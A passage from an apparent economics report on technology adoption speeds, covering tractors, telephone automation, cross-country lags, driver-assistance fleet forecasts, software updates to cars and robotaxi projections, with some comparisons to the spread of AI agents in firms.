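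International Harvester solved the problem in 1925 with the Farmall, which had high clearance and adjustable wheels. The company's executives had voted to stop funding the project in 1921, and it survived only because the company's president had set money aside. Ford had no such project. The old design made up 96% of the tractors that the four main manufacturers built from 1917 to 1928, and the new one made up more than 85% from 1933 to 1940.

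Gross tested this account on about a thousand Midwestern counties. From 1925 to 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by 0.4 percentage points more for every extra percentage point of farmland in wheat, and corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed. The results hold after controlling for farm size, debt, the number of horses and, in the 1930s, government relief. Gross estimates that Midwestern adoption would have been about 26% higher in 1930 if tractors had spread as fast in corn country as in wheat country.

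This is better evidence about the 1920s than a national model provides, because a single index of tractor quality doesn't distinguish a machine that was good for wheat from one that was nearly useless for corn. Wages explain more of the adoption in the 1940s. The design had matured by then, but the share of Midwestern farms with a tractor still rose from 44% to 71% in ten years. Gross thinks wartime labour shortages were the likely cause, which fits Manuelli and Seshadri's account.

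Replacement cycles did matter for farmers who had bought early. The 1940 census asked about the age of each farm's newest tractor. Wheat counties, which had adopted tractors first, had many more farms whose newest tractor dated from before 1930, while corn counties had more with one built after 1935.

John Deere's driverless tractors have also started with tillage, the job the company demonstrated in 2022. It has since announced autonomy kits of cameras, computers and software that fit new tractors and some already in use. As with the openpilot kit for cars, the number of eligible tractors still working limits the kits' early spread.

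The history of the Farmall suggests counting the field jobs a machine can do, as well as the number of tractors. If a self-driving kit works for tillage but not for planting or spraying, the farmer still needs a skilled driver for part of the season. Unless drivers are easy to hire by the day, the kit is then worth less than its share of the driving hours would imply.

### Telephone exchanges

Early telephone calls went through an operator, who connected the two lines by hand at a switchboard. Inventors had a mechanical replacement in the 1880s. AT&T ran most of the American network and was the country's largest company for most of the twentieth century. It began to automate only in the late 1910s, when operators were a very large part of its workforce (at one time, more than half). Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why automation took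 nearly a century.

AT&T had capital and technical knowledge, and it owned the company that made its equipment, so the usual explanations for slow adoption don't fit it very well. Feigenbaum and Gross point instead to the role of the operators, around whom the system had grown up. Call switching affected nearly every other activity in the business, so AT&T had to change both the firm and the machines to make them work together. For example, customers needed telephones with dials, and automatic exchanges had to be able to pass calls to manual ones.

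Once automation started, it moved at a fairly steady pace. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* reports that AT&T mechanised over half of the network between 1920 and 1940, or at least 2.5 percentage points a year. The rest took until the 1970s. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, so it spread further as the equipment improved and the areas that exchanges served grew. The wear of old switchboards was not the main reason for the delay.

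Suppose, using invented figures, that an automatic exchange costs $20,000 a year more to own and run than a manual switchboard, apart from wages, and saves $5 a year in operators' wages for each line. The automatic exchange pays for itself only above 4,000 lines. If better equipment halves the extra cost, every exchange with more than 2,000 lines becomes worth converting. A town with 2,500 lines and a worn-out switchboard would buy another manual switchboard before the improvement and an automatic exchange after it. Because large exchanges would convert first, the share of lines converted would be higher than the share of exchanges converted, as with companies and their workers.

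AT&T was a single firm with unusual control over its market. Its history is good evidence that connections between tasks can delay automation for decades, but it doesn't show how long the delay would be elsewhere.

### Lags between countries

The best-known estimate of how slowly technologies spread comes from comparing countries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries and estimated an average adoption lag of 42 years. Comin and Hobijn had earlier estimated a lag of 47 years from 15 technologies in 166 countries.

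The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country. Comin and Mestieri had records of quantities, such as tonnes of steel or numbers of computers, and inferred the arrival date from the shape of their growth. In their model, use of a technology grows fast just after it arrives, because each new version adds a lot when there are few others, and then grows more slowly. The equation for the logarithm of use therefore includes a multiple of this term:

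ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the current year, τ is the year of invention and D is the lag, so the bracket is the number of years since the technology arrived in the country. The term rises by about 0.1 a year after ten years, and by only 0.02 a year after fifty. If two countries are alike in income and other respects but growth is slowing more sharply in one, that country must have adopted later.

The method needs data from the curved part of the path. Comin and Mestieri had 1,841 combinations of country and technology and kept only the 65% whose estimates were plausible and precise. The averages for single technologies are 57 years for the tractor, 49 for the telephone, 47 for electricity, 36 for cars, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet.

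Newer technologies have shorter adoption lags, and lags have fallen faster outside the rich Western countries than within them. Some of the drop for the most recent technologies is probably an artefact. The internet dates from 1983 in these data, so a 2017 paper could not include a country that takes 42 years to adopt it. But lags have fallen across two centuries of inventions, so this can't explain the whole decline.

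A 42-year adoption lag helps to date when a country's fitment rate first rises above zero, but it doesn't measure how fast owners then replace their equipment. With the average lag of 57 years, the tractor would reach a country in 1949. If farmers there replaced 5% of their equipment each year, and always chose tractors, half of it would be tractors about 14 years later, in 1963. Treating the 42-year lag as a replacement cycle would give a turnover rate of 1 ÷ 42, or 2.4% a year. At that rate, it would take 29 years for half of American cars to have a new feature, instead of 12.6.

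In *Neoclassical Growth and the Adoption of Technologies*, Comin and Hobijn (2004) estimated how much of the productivity gap between 21 industrialised countries came from the range of technologies in use. Their estimate depended almost entirely on the worst technology a country still used, and very little on the newest one it had adopted. A country can therefore have a short adoption lag and still fall behind because it keeps its old equipment too long. Comin and Mestieri found that even after a technology had arrived, its use outside the West averaged only 47% of the Western level.

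The time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final level is a closer match for forecasting turnover. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 21 innovations that found it was 15 years, and another of 265 innovations in which most took 15 to 30 years. If adoption followed the turnover equation, those times would imply a combined rate (d·f + r + b) of roughly 7 to 15% a year. The equation is a rough guide here, since most of these technologies spread along an S-shaped curve and not at a constant rate.

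Hybrid corn, a higher-yielding kind of seed, makes a good comparison because farmers plant corn every year, so waiting for replacement caused almost no delay. Adoption still took 4 to 12 years to go from 10% to 90%, according to estimates that Manuelli and Seshadri derive from the economist Zvi Griliches's work. When replacement is this frequent, it sets an upper limit on the speed of adoption that is too high to be useful as a forecast.

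### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

An agent that operates an old accounting program by reading the screen and clicking buttons resembles the motor in the Taftville basement. A firm can add it quickly because nothing else has to change. If the comparison holds, agents could spread to most firms years before they have much effect on productivity, since the larger gains would come only after firms reorganise the work. But the first motors saved little mainly because fuel was a small part of the cost of production. Labour is a much larger part of the cost of office work, so an agent that takes over a clerk's steps one by one could save a lot even if the firm doesn't reorganise the work.

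The corn farmer's problem applies more directly to AI agents. Suppose an agent can do nine-tenths of an accounts clerk's work and a person must do the rest. A firm with ten clerks could perhaps manage with one or two, but a firm with one clerk may still have to employ someone. The small firm benefits from the freed time but can't cut its wage bill as easily. A tenfold difference in size can therefore affect adoption more than the age of either firm's software. Once the agent can do the last tenth, adoption among small firms could jump, as tractor adoption did in corn country after the Farmall, and a trend fitted to earlier years would miss the jump.

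The history of telephone operators is a warning for firms that hope to automate a narrow task. A clerk who pays invoices may also notice duplicates, remember which supplier is in dispute and answer the sales team's questions. However old its software is, the firm has to give those jobs to the agent or to someone else.

Wages affect the adoption of AI agents much as they affected the adoption of tractors. Employers compare the cost of an agent with the cost of the person who does the work now, so the same agent should spread faster where wages are high. Falling wages could slow adoption, as they probably did for tractors in the early 1930s.

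The physical side of the three cases is a poor guide to AI agents. Somebody had to build and install every motor, tractor and exchange, while a vendor can send an agent to a million customers in a day. A firm can also try an agent in one department and cancel it, which is much harder with a factory's power system. The stand-alone rate b can be large for software, whereas it was close to zero for a factory that wanted unit drive without rearranging its shafts.

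Firms whose vendor keeps their agent up to date can also get improvements without replacing it. The tractors in Manuelli and Seshadri's model never improve after the sale, and farmers who still had an old Fordson in 1940 would have had to buy another machine to get the Farmall's advantages. A firm that has customised its agent heavily is closer to the position of those farmers.

Unlike electric motors, agents can do some of the reorganising themselves. A coding agent, for example, can help rewrite the software that other agents have to work with. This should shorten the technical part of the delay, but it will do less to speed up decisions about who is responsible for what, which people still have to make.

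Economists have written so much about factory motors and tractors partly because these technologies spread slowly. Manuelli and Seshadri mention that cash machines replaced bank tellers rather quickly in India, and hybrid corn spread faster than most innovations in the studies they cite. A sample of famous delays can show what holds a technology back, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often that happens.

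## Driver assistance in American cars

Historians worked out how motors and tractors spread afterward, but for safety equipment in American cars there are also forecasts made years ahead, some of which can now be checked. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a nonprofit affiliate of the IIHS that compiles insurance data, has estimated since 2012 how many registered vehicles have each feature and when nearly all of them will. Carmakers can add some features by software update, but most of those in HLDI's forecasts depend on sensors that come with the car, so they spread almost entirely as people replace their cars.

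### How HLDI forecasts the fleet

HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) counts vehicles by model year, much as the turnover formula does, but with real data for each term. HLDI recorded whether each feature was standard, optional or unavailable on every model of every model year, then joined that list to S&P Global's registration counts for the 40 most recent model years. Automatic emergency braking, which first appeared in model year 2006, was standard on 20.6% of the vehicles registered in 2023 and optional on another 15.7%, so HLDI counts it as available on 36.3%.

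The number of cars offering a feature overstates the number that have it, because many buyers decline options. Thirteen carmakers gave HLDI identification numbers showing which options each car had. HLDI used these to estimate how often buyers chose options on other makers' cars, based on model year, size, class and base price. It concluded that 27.5% of registered vehicles had emergency braking in 2023, which implies that buyers chose it on about 44% of the cars that offered it as an option. The same calculation with HLDI's 2016 figures gives about one in eight.

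HLDI projects the fleet forward by estimating future sales and scrapping. For sales, it averaged new registrations over five recent years, leaving out 2020 because of the pandemic, and assumed growth of 0.7% a year. For scrapping, it calculated the share of vehicles that disappears at each year of age, averaged over 30 years of data. In HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012), for example, about 1.5% of vehicles left the fleet as they reached the age of three, so the 13.57 million model-year 2008 vehicles registered in 2010 were expected to fall to 13.37 million a year later. More recent editions also lower the scrapping rate slightly for each new model year, because cars have been lasting longer.

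The last step is to estimate how many vehicles will have the feature in future years. HLDI fits a curve to past data, using only two variables:

share with the feature = Φ(α + β × calendar year + γ × model year)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, rises steeply and then flattens just below 100%. Analysts fit α, β and γ to past data. The equation has no terms for prices, regulation or carmakers' plans, so analysts have to add a rule or an industry promise by hand. In 2012, for example, they set stability control to 100% for all model years after the government required it.

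### The forecasts

The table combines HLDI's 2024 results with forecasts for 2029 from its May 2025 update, as summarised by the National Safety Council, an American nonprofit. The council was still using the May 2025 edition in 2026.

| Feature | First model year | Available, 2023 | Fitted, 2023 | Fitted, 2029 (forecast) | On 95% of vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 80% | no estimate | no estimate | 2034 |
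| Rear camera | 2002 | 66% | 57% | 78% | 2040 |
| Rear parking sensors | 1995 | 58% | 47% | 68% | 2043 |
| Blind spot monitoring | 2007 | 44% | 30% | 56% | 2045 |
| Front emergency braking | 2006 | 36% | 28% | 55% | 2045 |
| Lane departure warning | 2005 | 41% | 28% | 54% | 2045 |
| Lane centering with adaptive cruise control | 2014 | 12% | 5% | 24% | after 2050 |
| Curve-adaptive headlights | 2004 | 13% | 7% | 16% | after 2050 |

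HLDI's 2024 edition forecast that 51% of vehicles would have emergency braking in 2028, so the 2025 update is consistent with it. Lane centering, the feature in the table closest to self-driving, is the furthest behind in adoption. About a quarter of vehicles should have it fifteen years after its introduction.

Owners nearly always leave emergency braking on, as the dealership observations cited earlier show, so its use is limited mainly by how many cars have it. Systems that help keep a car in its lane were also missing from many cars, and used to be switched off in many of the cars that had them. *ADAS and Automated Driving* (Moore, 2025), a set of slides for insurance regulators, reports that the average share switched on rose from 51% in a 2018 study to 87% in a 2024 one.

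### Slow fitment and slow turnover

In its 2012 edition, HLDI used a hypothetical case to separate the two sources of delay. Forward collision warning first appeared in model year 2000, and by 2010 it was still available on only about 1% of registered vehicles. On that path it would reach 95% in about 2050. If every new car had it from model year 2013, it would reach 95% in 2034. Fleet turnover alone would therefore take 21 years, and the slow addition of the feature to new cars would add about 16 more.

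Three features that carmakers now fit to nearly all new cars show a similar split:

| Feature | First model year | Nearly all new cars | Half of vehicles | 95% of vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | 1995 | 2011 (rule) | about 2015 | 2034 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | 2018 (rule) | about 2022 | 2040 |
| Front emergency braking | 2006 | 2022 (industry pledge) | about 2028 | 2045 |

In each case, 16 years passed between the first model year and the date by which nearly all new cars were due to have the feature. Another 22 or 23 years then pass before 95% of vehicles have it. (The figures for stability control count availability, since HLDI had no data on take-up.)

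The feature reaches half the fleet about 20 to 22 years after its introduction, compared with 9 to 12 years if every new car had come with it from the start. The slow rise in the share of new cars with the feature therefore accounts for roughly half of the wait for the typical car, although turnover accounts for most of the wait for the last cars. Under the earlier rule of thumb, a steady rise in that share adds a delay of half the rise's length, or about eight years for a 16-year rise. The actual delay was somewhat longer because the share stayed low for years and then rose quickly.

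Every new light vehicle has had to have stability control since September 2011, so its spread since then shows fleet turnover without uncertainty about how many new vehicles have it. The feature was unavailable on 53% of registered vehicles in 2014, according to HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2015), and on 20% in 2023. That share fell by about a tenth of its value each year. If that continued, it would reach 5% in about 2036, two years later than HLDI's forecast.

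### Rules, pledges and packages

Stability control was standard on 91% of car models in model year 2010, the year before the rule requiring it took effect, although carmakers were probably preparing for the rule by then. The effect of a rule is clearer for rear cameras. They were standard on 49% of models and optional on 46% in model year 2016, and standard on 98% in 2019, after the May 2018 deadline, so the rule mainly turned an option into standard equipment. Carmakers also made driver side airbags standard on 92% of models in 2010, though no federal rule required them.

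Automatic emergency braking spread through a voluntary commitment. The IIHS and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, persuaded twenty carmakers to put it on nearly all their vehicles by the production year starting in September 2022. Progress was uneven at first. NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking* lists ten companies that had put it on more than half of their vehicles by August 2018. The feature was standard on 7% of models in model year 2016, 43% in 2019 and 78% in 2023. These percentages count every model equally, regardless of sales. The share of vehicles with the feature was higher, and the IIHS says that practically every new passenger vehicle now has front crash prevention, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine.

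The commitment worked less well for vehicles weighing 8,500 to 10,000 pounds, which had a later goal of 2025. According to Automotive Fleet's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light duty vehicles*, Ford had put emergency braking on 78% of these vehicles and General Motors on 6%.

HLDI's forecasts give a rough idea of how much the pledge sped up adoption. In 2015 it estimated that 95% of vehicles would have front crash prevention by 2045, or by 2039 under a hypothetical rule covering all 2016 models. HLDI's *Predicted availability and fitment of safety features on registered vehicles* (2017) put the date five years earlier than its first estimate because of the pledge. Some of this gain would probably have come anyway, since sensors were getting cheaper and Honda had started to offer a camera-based system on the Accord in 2013.

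Some features spread because they share hardware with others. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) describes a single forward-facing camera that serves emergency braking, lane departure warning and automatic high beams. On some Mazdas, buyers could add adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning and high beam assist, but only if the car already had emergency braking. Each of these three additions was present for 48% of the total insured time in the study, which is consistent with Mazda selling them mostly as a set. Rear automatic braking came only with the front crash prevention package.

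Once a carmaker has put the camera in every car, adding another function that uses it costs much less. No rule or pledge covered lane departure warning, yet it went from standard on 3% of models in 2016 to 65% in 2023, and high beam assist went from 6% to 69%. The timing fits a spillover from the braking pledge, but falling sensor prices would have produced a similar pattern. If an agent needs the same cameras and computers as an existing feature, how widely that hardware is already installed would be a better starting point for a forecast than the record of earlier agents.

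The share of models that come with a feature can also fall. HLDI's *Predicted availability and prevalence of safety features on registered vehicles* (2020) shows that curve-adaptive headlights, which turn with the steering wheel, were standard on 17% of models in 2015 and 11% in 2019. The IIHS had found that ordinary headlights could earn its top rating, and HLDI thinks this may have removed a reason to fit curve-adaptive ones.

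### The emergency braking rule

The rule that NHTSA finalised in 2024 goes further than the pledge, requiring cars to stop without hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour. The deadline is September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). A carmakers' group called the 62-mile-an-hour requirement unrealistic and asked a court to overturn the rule. In September 2025, Shepardson's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reported that the planned delay to 2031 was meant to give carmakers time for the harder parts of the standard. In April 2026, Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) described the stricter standards as still on their way and noted complaints in Congress that such equipment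 makes new cars more expensive.

Since nearly every new car already has emergency braking, the rule's main effect will be on quality. The IIHS found in 2022 that the systems worked less well at night. Tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, found that night-time braking for pedestrians had improved by 2025 but still varied widely between models. HLDI has a separate forecast for braking that detects pedestrians (21% of vehicles in 2023 and 95% by 2046), but it doesn't distinguish systems that work well from those that work badly.

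Earlier features took about 23 years to go from being fitted to all new vehicles to being in 95% of vehicles on the road. If better braking follows the same pattern, it would reach 95% in 2052 with a 2029 deadline, or in 2054 with a 2031 deadline. About 32 million vehicles would be sold between the two deadlines. Some would meet the stricter standard anyway, but the rest would stay on the road for an average of 18 years.

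NHTSA also recommends features to buyers through a rating programme. According to a Federal Register (2025) notice, the agency had planned to add blind spot warning, lane keeping assistance and pedestrian braking to the programme from model year 2026, but delayed the changes by a year at the industry's request.

### How well the forecasts did

HLDI and the IIHS have published enough five-year forecasts to compare with HLDI's later estimates. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* gives the forecasts made from 2018 data, and HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2022) gives the estimates for 2021.

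| Last year of data | Feature | Target year | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Emergency braking | 2021 | about 5% | 18% |
| 2016 | Rear camera | 2021 | over 50% | 49% |
| 2018 | Emergency braking | 2023 | 24% | 28% |
| 2018 | Curve-adaptive headlights | 2023 | 10% | 7% |
| 2019 | Emergency braking | 2024 | 25–30% | about 32% |

The last estimate is 32.4%, which Moore used in June 2025. The slide has no year for this figure, but 2024 fits the rise of about five percentage points a year since 2021.

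The forecasts did well on rear cameras and badly on the first attempt at emergency braking. In 2017, nearly all new models already offered a camera, and the date of the rule was known. Emergency braking was on only about 1% of vehicles, and its spread depended on how soon carmakers fitted it before the 2022 deadline. Many did so years early. All three forecasts for emergency braking were too low, though by much less once the data included a year or two of faster adoption. The headlight forecast was too high because carmakers had cut back on the feature.

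Errors in estimating turnover have mattered less over five years. In 2020 HLDI ran a second forecast in which new registrations fell as they had in the 2007–09 recession, including a 42% drop in a single year. That lowered the forecast for emergency braking in 2024 from 30% to 25%. The 2017 forecast was off by 13 percentage points without any such drop in sales.

Over longer periods, turnover matters more. In 2012, HLDI predicted that stability control would reach 95% of vehicles in 2029. It moved that date to 2032 in 2015, to 2035 in *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2023), and back to 2034 a year later. Carmakers' decisions can't explain these changes, because the rule requiring stability control was already in force. The most likely cause is that the 2012 edition assumed cars would be scrapped at the same rate as in the past, but they lasted longer. For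 most other features, the 95% date has moved by two years or less since 2017. This shows that the method is consistent, but not yet that it is accurate, because none of those dates has arrived.

The scores are weakened by the fact that the "later estimates" also come from HLDI and, for optional equipment, rest on data from a limited number of carmakers. Kay Wakeman of HLDI told actuaries in 2025 that a car's identification number often does not show which options it has, according to CAS's *The Shifting Vehicle Fleet*. When HLDI left out one carmaker at a time, most of its estimates barely changed, but a few carmakers made a larger difference.

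HLDI lists other limits of its model. The S-shaped curve always approaches 100%, although no feature has reached it and some people keep old cars as collectables, so HLDI forecasts when a feature will reach 95% of the fleet. The model also uses totals for each model year, so it can't account for a shift in sales towards makes that add a feature sooner. It leaves out the longer life of cars with good crash prevention, because small changes in scrapping made little difference in HLDI's tests.

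Fleet turnover limits how fast a feature can spread. New registrations equal about 5.5% of the fleet each year, so a feature that comes only with new cars can't gain more than about 27 percentage points in five years. Emergency braking could have reached at most about 28% of vehicles in 2021, and it reached 18%. Lane centering was on 5% of vehicles in 2023, so it could be on at most 38% in 2029, if every car sold between those years had it. HLDI forecasts 24%. A driving agent that needed new sensors would face the same limit, and how close it came to it would depend mainly on how soon carmakers made those sensors standard.

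## Voice assistants and robotaxis

AI can reach the road faster than the fleet turns over, because carmakers can send software to cars they have already sold and taxi companies can keep a small number of new cars in use for much of the day.

### Gemini in cars already sold

In April 2026 General Motors announced that Google's Gemini would replace Google Assistant, the voice assistant in many of its cars. A driver can ask Gemini to find a coffee shop and text a friend about running late, then ask for a shop with outdoor seating instead. Gemini is an agent only in a modest sense, since it links a few small tasks and does not drive the car.

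GM (2026) put the number of vehicles in the United States eligible for the update at about 4 million, all from model year 2022 or later. That is 1.4% of the 289 million vehicles on the road. Americans register about 4 million new vehicles every three months, so the update could reach as many vehicles as a feature added to every new vehicle for three months.

A driver can use Gemini in an eligible car only if the car has "Google built-in" (a dashboard system that runs Google's apps in the car itself) and an active connection through OnStar (GM's communications service). The owner must have signed in to Google's app store, set the assistant to US English and agreed to switch to Gemini. According to *Gemini OTA Update for Google built-in*, a GM TechLink bulletin for dealers, the dashboard must also run Android 11 or higher. All 2025 and later cars with Google built-in can run Gemini when they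 leave the factory, but some older ones need another update first. Google releases the app to customers' accounts in batches, and GM does not control the timing, so an owner who meets every condition may still have to wait. Dealers may not accept the upgrade on a customer's behalf, and customers who accept it can go back to the old assistant.

Neither the announcement nor the bulletin gives the number of owners who have switched Gemini on, so 1.4% is an upper limit on the share of American vehicles that have it through this update. That limit rises only as GM sells more cars with a compatible dashboard.

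### How many owners take a free update

HLDI has measured how many Hyundai and Kia owners accepted a free anti-theft software update. Many of the two companies' cars from model years 2011 to 2022 had no electronic immobiliser, and videos on social media showed how to steal them. In February 2023 the companies began offering software that lets the car start only if a key is in the ignition. Owners had to take the car in to get the update.

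HLDI's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) and its 2024 edition matched Hyundai's and Kia's records of upgraded cars with insurance data.

| Make | Eligible vehicles in the 2025 data | Upgraded by December 2023 | Upgraded by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai | 3.5 million | 30% | 41% |
| Kia | 2.9 million | 28% | 40% |

Across the two makes, 29% of eligible cars got the software in the first eleven months, and about 16% of the remaining cars got it in 2024. The retrofit rate nearly halved in a year, as one would expect if the keenest owners got it first. If the rate kept halving every year, take-up would level off at about half of the eligible cars.

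The companies reported much higher figures, 61% for Hyundai and 60% for Kia by July 2024. HLDI suggested that the gap arose partly because its own data stopped in December 2023, but that can't be the main reason, because its figures for December 2024 were still only about 40%. A more likely reason is that HLDI's count of eligible vehicles includes cars that have since left the road. Among Hyundais that still had an insurance record in December 2024, the upgraded share ranged from 42% in Wyoming to 73% in the highest state, so even the lowest state was above the national figure of 41%. Drivers who keep theft insurance may be more careful than average, which would raise these shares. For cars still in use, the upgraded share is probably 50 to 60%.

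That is close to the usual result for safety recalls. Fortune (2023) reported that on average only about 60% of owners complete a recall. It also quoted a Hyundai owner who said that nobody had told her about the software and that she would have taken the car in at once if she had known. Some of the other 40% are probably like her and might have accepted an update that appeared on the dashboard.

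Theft claims on the most vulnerable cars at times exceeded 37 a year per 1,000 insured vehicles, compared with fewer than three for all makes. HLDI found that upgraded cars had 46% fewer theft claims than eligible cars without the software, after adjusting for location, driver and model.

Gemini is much easier to install than the anti-theft software, since the owner only has to agree on a screen, but a better voice assistant is worth less to the owner than protection against theft. If 40 to 60% of eligible GM owners switched it on, Gemini would be active in 1.6 to 2.4 million cars, or 0.6 to 0.8% of the American fleet. The 40 to 60% range is a guess by analogy. It would be too low if GM's reminders worked well, and too high if most drivers preferred the assistant on their phones.

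About 15% of the affected Hyundais could not take the software fix, according to Fortune. In December 2025, Cars.com's *Hyundai, Kia to Address Theft Vulnerability by Upgrading 4 Million Vehicles* reported that the companies had agreed to fit a metal sleeve around the ignition cylinder of more than 4 million vehicles, including some that had previously qualified only for the software. Owners have until March 2027 to visit a dealer, so they will probably be as reluctant to get the sleeve as they were to get the software.

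### Tesla's older computers

Tesla sends new driving software to its cars over the internet, so it should be the best case for deployment through updates. In 2019 it introduced a computer called Hardware 3 and said the cars had all the equipment they needed for full self-driving. Some owners paid an extra $8,000 to $15,000 for software called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which still requires the driver to watch the road.

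In April 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, admitted that Hardware 3 could not run driving software that works without supervision. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read and write data, is 48 gigabytes a second, an eighth of Hardware 4's, according to *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了！民间大神手动把特斯拉HW3硬件升到HW4* (2026), from the Chinese motoring site Sina Auto. Since June, Tesla has sent Hardware 3 cars a reduced version called V14 Lite and kept the full version for Hardware 4.

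Musk promised owners who had bought FSD outright either new hardware or a discounted trade-in, and talked of small workshops in major cities to do the conversions. By August Tesla had given no timetable. An independent team had meanwhile converted a 2022 Model 3 by replacing the computer and every camera, adding adapters to the existing cables and modifying some of the car's control software. This shows that the conversion is possible, but gives little indication of its cost at scale. An analyst cited by Sina Auto thought Tesla might charge $3,000 to $5,000. About 4 million Teslas worldwide have Hardware 3, so converting all of them at that price would cost $12 billion to $20 billion.

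At its quarterly earnings call in October, Tesla skipped a question about Hardware 3 upgrades that was among the five most popular with shareholders (Lambert, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, 2026). On December 3 a shareholder asked Musk whether owners could transfer their FSD purchase to a new car with Hardware 4 and get a discount on the car. Musk agreed but gave no amount, date or conditions (Sina Auto, *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD*, 2026), and he did not say what had happened to the workshops.

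That offer would put Hardware 3 owners back on the replacement cycle, because they would have to buy a new car. The new car would still need a driver's supervision for now, even with FSD V15, which Tesla began sending out on November 21. Tesla is aiming for unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only for cars that join its taxi fleet and stay inside the fleet's service areas (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Owners of the Model Y would go first. Tesla had not yet explained what they would earn or who would insure the cars (Mehrotra, 2026, *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*).

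A retrofit can reach only the cars with eligible hardware, and Tesla's experience shows that their number can fall, because software tends to need more computing power as it improves. A forecaster who believed Tesla in 2019 would have counted every Hardware 3 car as a future self-driving car, and would have been wrong about 4 million of them. It is safer to count only cars that already run the software, and to expect the oldest of them to lose eligibility when the next major version arrives.

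### Two forecasts for self-driving cars

Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a Canadian research organisation, expects self-driving cars to spread about as slowly as earlier car technologies. In *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (2026), he estimates that around 2045 half of new cars will be "Level 5", meaning they can drive themselves anywhere a person normally could, and that around 2060 half of all cars will be. He assumes that Level 5 cars will go on sale in the late 2020s, at a high price and with limited performance.

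| Decade | Share of new cars | Share of all cars | Share of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030s | 2–5% | 1–2% | 1–4% |
| 2040s | 20–40% | 10–20% | 10–30% |
| 2050s | 40–60% | 20–40% | 30–50% |
| 2060s | 80–100% | 40–60% | 50–80% |

The table is based on precedents from earlier car technologies. Automatic transmissions took about 50 years to saturate the American market, and airbags became a federal requirement 25 years after their introduction. Litman argues that self-driving is more complex and expensive than either, so it should take longer. For most travel to be in self-driving cars by 2045, nearly every car built after 2035 would have to drive itself, and owners would have to scrap many working cars.

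*Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, a report from the think tank RethinkX (Arbib and Seba, 2017), predicted that self-driving electric taxis would provide 95% of the passenger miles Americans travel within ten years of regulators' approval. Arbib and Seba assumed approval in 2021, so they expected the taxis to reach 95% by about 2030.

The two forecasts differ by decades mainly because RethinkX expected people to stop using their cars rather than replace them with self-driving ones. A passenger can try a robotaxi by downloading an app, while still owning a car. In the turnover equation, RethinkX attributed nearly all adoption to the stand-alone rate b, while Litman attributed it to replacement. Arbib and Seba criticised other forecasters for treating self-driving as a feature of privately owned cars, which would still spend 96% of their time parked.

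Shared cars can provide the same travel with a much smaller fleet. Arbib and Seba expected each robotaxi to drive at least ten times as much as a private car. They forecast that the American fleet would shrink from 247 million vehicles in 2020 to 44 million in 2030, with 26 million robotaxis and 18 million private cars. Robotaxis would be about 60% of the vehicles but provide 95% of the miles. At 16 million registrations a year, the American car market could supply 26 million robotaxis in under two years, so the replacement cycle would hardly slow their deployment.

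Litman also reports that people drive newer private cars more, about 15,000 miles in a car's first year, 10,000 in its tenth and 5,000 in its fifteenth. Cars more than ten years old make up about half the fleet but only 20% of the miles. The data are from 2012, and cars have lasted longer since then, so the gap may now be smaller.

In the middle row of the earlier scrapping table, a feature on every new car reaches half the fleet after about nine and a half years. With the mileages above, and assuming cars older than 15 years still cover 5,000 miles a year, it reaches half of all miles driven after a little over six years. Most of the gap between the two forecasts must therefore come from sharing, not from private owners driving their new cars more.

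RethinkX's forecast depends on price. Arbib and Seba calculated that a robotaxi ride would cost a quarter to half as much per mile as running a car the owner had already paid for. They expected this saving to lead people to abandon nearly 100 million working vehicles. If robotaxis were cheaper only than buying and running a new car, most owners would wait until their current car wore out, and adoption would follow the replacement cycle.

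Litman expects self-driving taxis to cost less than taxis with drivers but more than running a private car. He also thinks that shared cars will be inconvenient in the suburbs and rural areas where most Americans live. He adds that many optimistic forecasts come from people with a financial interest in the industry, and that they rely on the history of digital cameras and smartphones instead of cars. Those financial interests are a reason for care, but they don't show that the forecasts are wrong. The history of cars is also a flawed precedent, since airbags and transmissions are poor guides to a service that people can use without buying a car.

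### Waymo as a test

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is large enough to test some of these assumptions. According to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), it had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and was giving more than half a million paid rides a week. The report relies on people familiar with the company's plans, who also said it intended to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026.

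The best data are from California, where Waymo reports to the state's Public Utilities Commission. It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, a record and 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). From July to September its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state. The average passenger ride was 4.25 miles, and the cars had no rider for 47.9% of their miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

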